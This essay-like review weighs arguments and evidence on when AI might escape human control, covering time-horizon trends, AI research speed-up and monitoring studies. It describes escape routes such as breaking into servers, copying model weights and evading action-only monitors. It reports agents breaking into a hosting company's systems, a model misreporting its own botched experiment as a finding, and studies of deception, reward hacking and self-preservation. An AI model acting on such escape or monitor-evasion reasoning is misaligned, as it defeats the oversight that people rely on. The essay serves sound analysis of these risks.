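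The psychologist Gary Marcus accepts that the result is amazing but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he stresses that a gifted mathematician guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus likens the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but did not generalise to much else.

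Chess seems too narrow a comparison for a model that also writes software and runs as an agent, but the point about checking is good. A system can practise millions of times on problems where a computer marks the answer, but not on judgements whose results take years to appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts this distinction but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that the same methods should work on anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, along with his remark that a week earlier forecasters still expected the proof in 2035.

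Much of what an AI would need to do to escape control is testable in this sense. An attempt to break into a server succeeds or fails, and a copied model either runs on the new machine or doesn't. Deceiving a particular group of people for months, or planning against opponents who adapt, is more like the open-ended work Marcus has in mind. If the testable skills are enough for escape, LeCun and Marcus could be right about human-level intelligence and still be wrong to feel safe. If escape also takes long-term judgement, the gap they describe delays it, but their argument doesn't show for how long.

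### Can engineers build AI that stays controllable?

LeCun also proposes a design in which an AI would use its world model to predict the results of several possible plans. It would score those results against its task and against built-in guardrails, such as a rule against hurting people, then carry out the plan with the best score. LeCun argues that the system could not choose to ignore its guardrails, because every action would have to pass through this step. A language model has no such separate step. It learns good behaviour from examples and may not carry it over to new situations.

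The design shifts the difficulty to writing a guardrail that describes harm correctly and building a world model that can predict it. A system that searches hard for high-scoring plans will also tend to find harmful ones that a badly written guardrail fails to exclude.

Other optimists rely less on a particular design. In 2023, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI is a tool that people build, own and control, and that expecting it to want anything is a category error. A related argument, which appears several times in the podcast material that Koçak and colleagues studied, is that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and nobody has to give one to a machine. But Russell's coffee machine would resist shutdown without any survival instinct. Andreessen's writing is popular with accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some of them do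 not promise control and would welcome AI as humanity's successor.

Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 book *The Coming Wave* is mostly about how rarely societies have contained a powerful technology, though Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is sometimes counted among the optimists. He argues that containment must be made possible through technical safeguards, audits, control over key supplies such as chips, and international agreements. He has since said that Microsoft will build only a "humanist" superintelligence, with limits that keep people in charge, but this plan doesn't bind other companies.

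These arguments concern what people could build, but a forecast depends on what they will build, and LeCun's own remarks about that are not encouraging. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the Hugging Face incident "totally preventable" and the test environments "leaky and horribly designed", and said that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. He may well be right. But if leading companies make avoidable mistakes with today's agents, knowing that stronger ones could be built safely is only limited reassurance.

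LeCun would answer that people will have time to learn from the mistakes. He expects capabilities to grow gradually, new findings to spread quickly through the industry, and personal AI assistants to screen out manipulation by hostile systems, much as spam filters screen email. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Koçak and colleagues compared the two men's cases and traced the disagreement mainly to whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy holds that there would be no second attempt after an extinction. LeCun's optimism depends on his own forecast of gradual progress, so someone who expects AI to rapidly and repeatedly improve itself has little reason to share it.

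### Does intelligence bring power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, grant more about AI's abilities than LeCun does but still reject the usual story of AI escaping human control. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their position. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades, rather than to a separate species with its own plans. A new method has to become a product, then people have to adopt it, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it. In safety-critical fields, adoption trails invention by decades.

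Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence matters less for control than power, the ability to change one's surroundings. AI gets most of its power from people who decide to give it some, and a company would not hand an important system to an AI that had failed in less important jobs. Defenders can also restrict permissions, monitor behaviour, install automatic cut-offs and use AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mostly about R(t) rather than C(t), because they argue that society can keep raising the level of ability an AI would need to escape control.

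They have since moved closer to the people they disagree with. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they say the useful question is how to make trials faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They want a wide range of defences and call resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, the most neglected of them.

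Their account works well for hospitals, courts and banks, but less well for an AI that acts without anyone having adopted it. Hugging Face had not adopted the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July. The superhuman researchers that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would work inside the companies that built them, where eager staff can put inventions to use quickly. An AI trying to escape from such a company would not have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures.

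Kapoor and colleagues could reply that automated AI research is itself open-ended, and that agents in the team's first trials could not yet do it. They could also reply that breaking into a system falls far short of staying beyond everyone's reach, and that people did stop the July agents. Both replies make the case for slow adoption depend on measurable facts about AI research and defence. They also make it a case for escape being delayed. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think that escape is hard and that society can make it harder, but society might not build the necessary resilience in time.

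### The charge of distraction

Some scholars of AI ethics object to the whole discussion, arguing that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from more immediate harms, such as misinformation and disruption to jobs. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) documents that researchers also question the motives behind claims about AGI and the claims' scientific standing. The linguist Emily Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and has served as marketing since its first use in the 1950s.

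The charge of distraction is about priorities, not timing. Someone could accept it fully and still expect AI to become capable of escaping control in 2028, or in 2080. Bender's criticism does affect how to ask the question, because "when will AI be able to escape?" treats many different systems as a single developing system. We can easily ask instead whether a particular agent, with particular permissions, could get past a particular set of safeguards.

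## The evidence on the points of disagreement

People who expect AI to become capable of escaping human control within years and those who expect it to take decades disagree partly about things researchers can measure. They differ on how fast AI systems are becoming able to work on their own, whether AI is speeding up AI research, and whether systems would use dangerous abilities without anyone noticing.

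### How fast is autonomy growing?

Steady, fast growth in what AI can do without human help would support estimates of a few years, unless that growth appears only on well-defined tasks whose results can be checked. Growth limited to such tasks would support estimates of decades, or LeCun's view that present methods lack something essential.

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

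METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h divided by 4^(1/b).

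A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the human times resemble those of a new hire or freelancer, not of someone who already knows the project. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but it always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

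From 2019 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

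The horizon would have to double about 7.4 times to grow from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. Counting from February 2026, that would take about 27 months at the fast rate, until roughly May 2028, or 52 months at the slow rate, until roughly June 2030. The 2,000-hour target is arbitrary, since nobody knows what horizon would be enough for an AI to escape control.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
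|---|---|---|
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 18 | 34 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 27 | 52 |
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 31 | 60 |
| 22 minutes (if 12 hours is 33 times too long) | 45 | 87 |

The growth rate matters more here than the starting point, and it is also more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

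The target may be too high. Cotra points out that few projects are truly year-long tasks, because people break them into pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and hand out pieces to others. Going from 12 hours to 80 would take only 2.7 doublings, or 10 to 19 months. Cotra thinks dividing the work this way probably won't fully succeed, since splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

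### Do the horizons hold up in real work?

The last row of the table comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a criticism by the writer Ramez Naam (2026). Naam estimated METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and compared the estimates with data on how AI performs in OpenAI's and Google's own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

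A constant error of that size would delay the date by only about 18 months at the fast rate, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. This is only an illustration, since it uses a figure for 80% success to correct a 50% horizon. Naam's other finding matters more because it means the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the horizon in real work doubled only once a year, going from 22 minutes to 2,000 hours would take more than twelve years.

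OpenAI's own figures suggest why the trends differ. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of research tasks agents finished without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Putting the middle of each band into the formula above gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. On these figures, the agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. The calculation is rough because it uses two data points for each month, but it agrees with Naam's ratios, which imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

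Both kinds of progress matter for escaping control. An AI that can attempt a break-in many times needs only one success, so a low success rate may be enough. Staying hidden is harder, because one mistake can give the AI away. An AI with a 99% chance of going unnoticed each day has only about a 40% chance of going unnoticed for 90 days.

Tests of open-ended work also show weaknesses. Epoch AI gives models some of its regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) found that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. *How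 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, and none met the employee standard.

Work that falls short of that standard can still be useful, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Models do meet the standard on individual tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

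METR found similar limits on judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that AI capabilities have accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

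These results support the sceptics on judgement and reliability, and are a good reason not to read METR's chart as a countdown. They are less reassuring about hacking, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, the most the test can measure.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The argument for the earliest dates depends on AI speeding up the work of building better AI. If progress stays steady even as AI does more of that work, the forecasting panels' dates of around mid-century look more reasonable.

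Google DeepMind has given apparently conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. When it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company attributed the new model's better-than-expected score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

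Both statements could be true. The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI can help a great deal with that work while overall progress stays on its old trend, especially if each advance is harder than the last. The pace may also have changed between October and late November. The October report is better evidence about speed than the article because it compares progress with an earlier trend, while a faster release schedule can mean smaller steps between models.

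AI could write most of the code without making research much faster, because the remaining work would still take as long as before. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even instant coding would speed it up only about 1.7 times. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the project's total time, which includes waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. This calculation leaves out the benefit of extra experiments that faster coding lets researchers run.

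In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than these activities because research has many bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged the results.

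OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that agents were still much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI estimated that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Agents that can do some tasks that take days can therefore still fail at most tasks that take an afternoon.

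The strongest evidence of a real speed-up is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but outsiders cannot check much of the basis for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

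The AI 2027 team's new forecasts depend largely on this estimate, so they share its weakness. A single estimate for one company in one month also cannot show whether AI has given research one large boost or a boost that will keep growing.

### Would systems use such abilities, and would anyone notice?

Even very capable systems would stay under control if they had no tendency to resist it, or if people reliably caught them when they tried. Evidence that systems tend to resist control, or that monitoring is weak, therefore supports the view that trouble will come soon after the capabilities arrive.

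Experts draw different lessons from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio's UN panel sees the three conditions for loss of control coming together, while LeCun blames badly designed tests and Tucker and colleagues blame corporate oversight. Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, writing about the summer's AI news in general, similarly argue that hacking of this kind results from poor security and that talk of a "runaway" model shifts blame from the company to its product (Gebru and Bender 2026, *「超知能」近づく？*).

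Poor security can explain how the agents broke in, but not why they tried. The incident should therefore worry both those who thought agents would stay within bounds without strong barriers and those who trusted leading companies to build such barriers. It is weak evidence about lasting escape, because people stopped the agents. OpenAI has since built an evaluation modelled on the incident, and calls GPT-6 Astra its model best aligned with human intentions. A good result on such a test would be encouraging, though less so if the model could tell it was being tested.

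In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also reported that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, were more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. If monitors become less effective, the level of ability an AI needs to escape control, R(t), falls.

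The wider research evidence is more limited than the headlines suggest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three authors independently rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory.

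| Property | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments; unclear whether models really pursue a goal or match patterns in artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, learning the wrong goal | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
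| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The most rigorous study found against it |

Overall, Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", by which they mean that some evidence points that way but has serious flaws, not that the probability is low. No study they reviewed scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. That may never change for the most dangerous abilities, since a fully realistic test of self-replication would require letting an AI replicate in the real world. The review probably includes too many striking results because its selection favoured influential papers, which makes its cautious verdict more notable.

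However, the review covers systems only up to mid-2025. Its conclusion about situational awareness already looks dated, because Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models regularly detect tests. Its evidence also predates the Hugging Face incident, which affected a real company's systems and so provides some of the evidence from outside the laboratory that earlier studies lacked. Sceptics can reasonably cite the review to say that nobody has demonstrated the full set of dangerous properties, but it does not show that today's models lack them.

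### How well have forecasters done?

Cotra's forecasts show how quickly careful estimates can go out of date. In 2020, at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, she built an influential model that estimated the computing power needed to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Her median date for its arrival was around 2050, but two years later she moved it to about 2040.

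In January 2026 Cotra made a much narrower forecast, about METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The best model measured by then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end. She allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, at least some of the time. By March, Cotra considered her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. At the doubling time in METR's November update, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 82 hours by December, which is twice the top of her January range but short of her March guess.

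Her mistake supports the view that AI will progress quickly on software tasks, but she was not forecasting when AI could defeat its safeguards. Her January range of 15 to 40 hours was also narrow for such an uncertain quantity. It spans only 1.4 doublings, while the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6.
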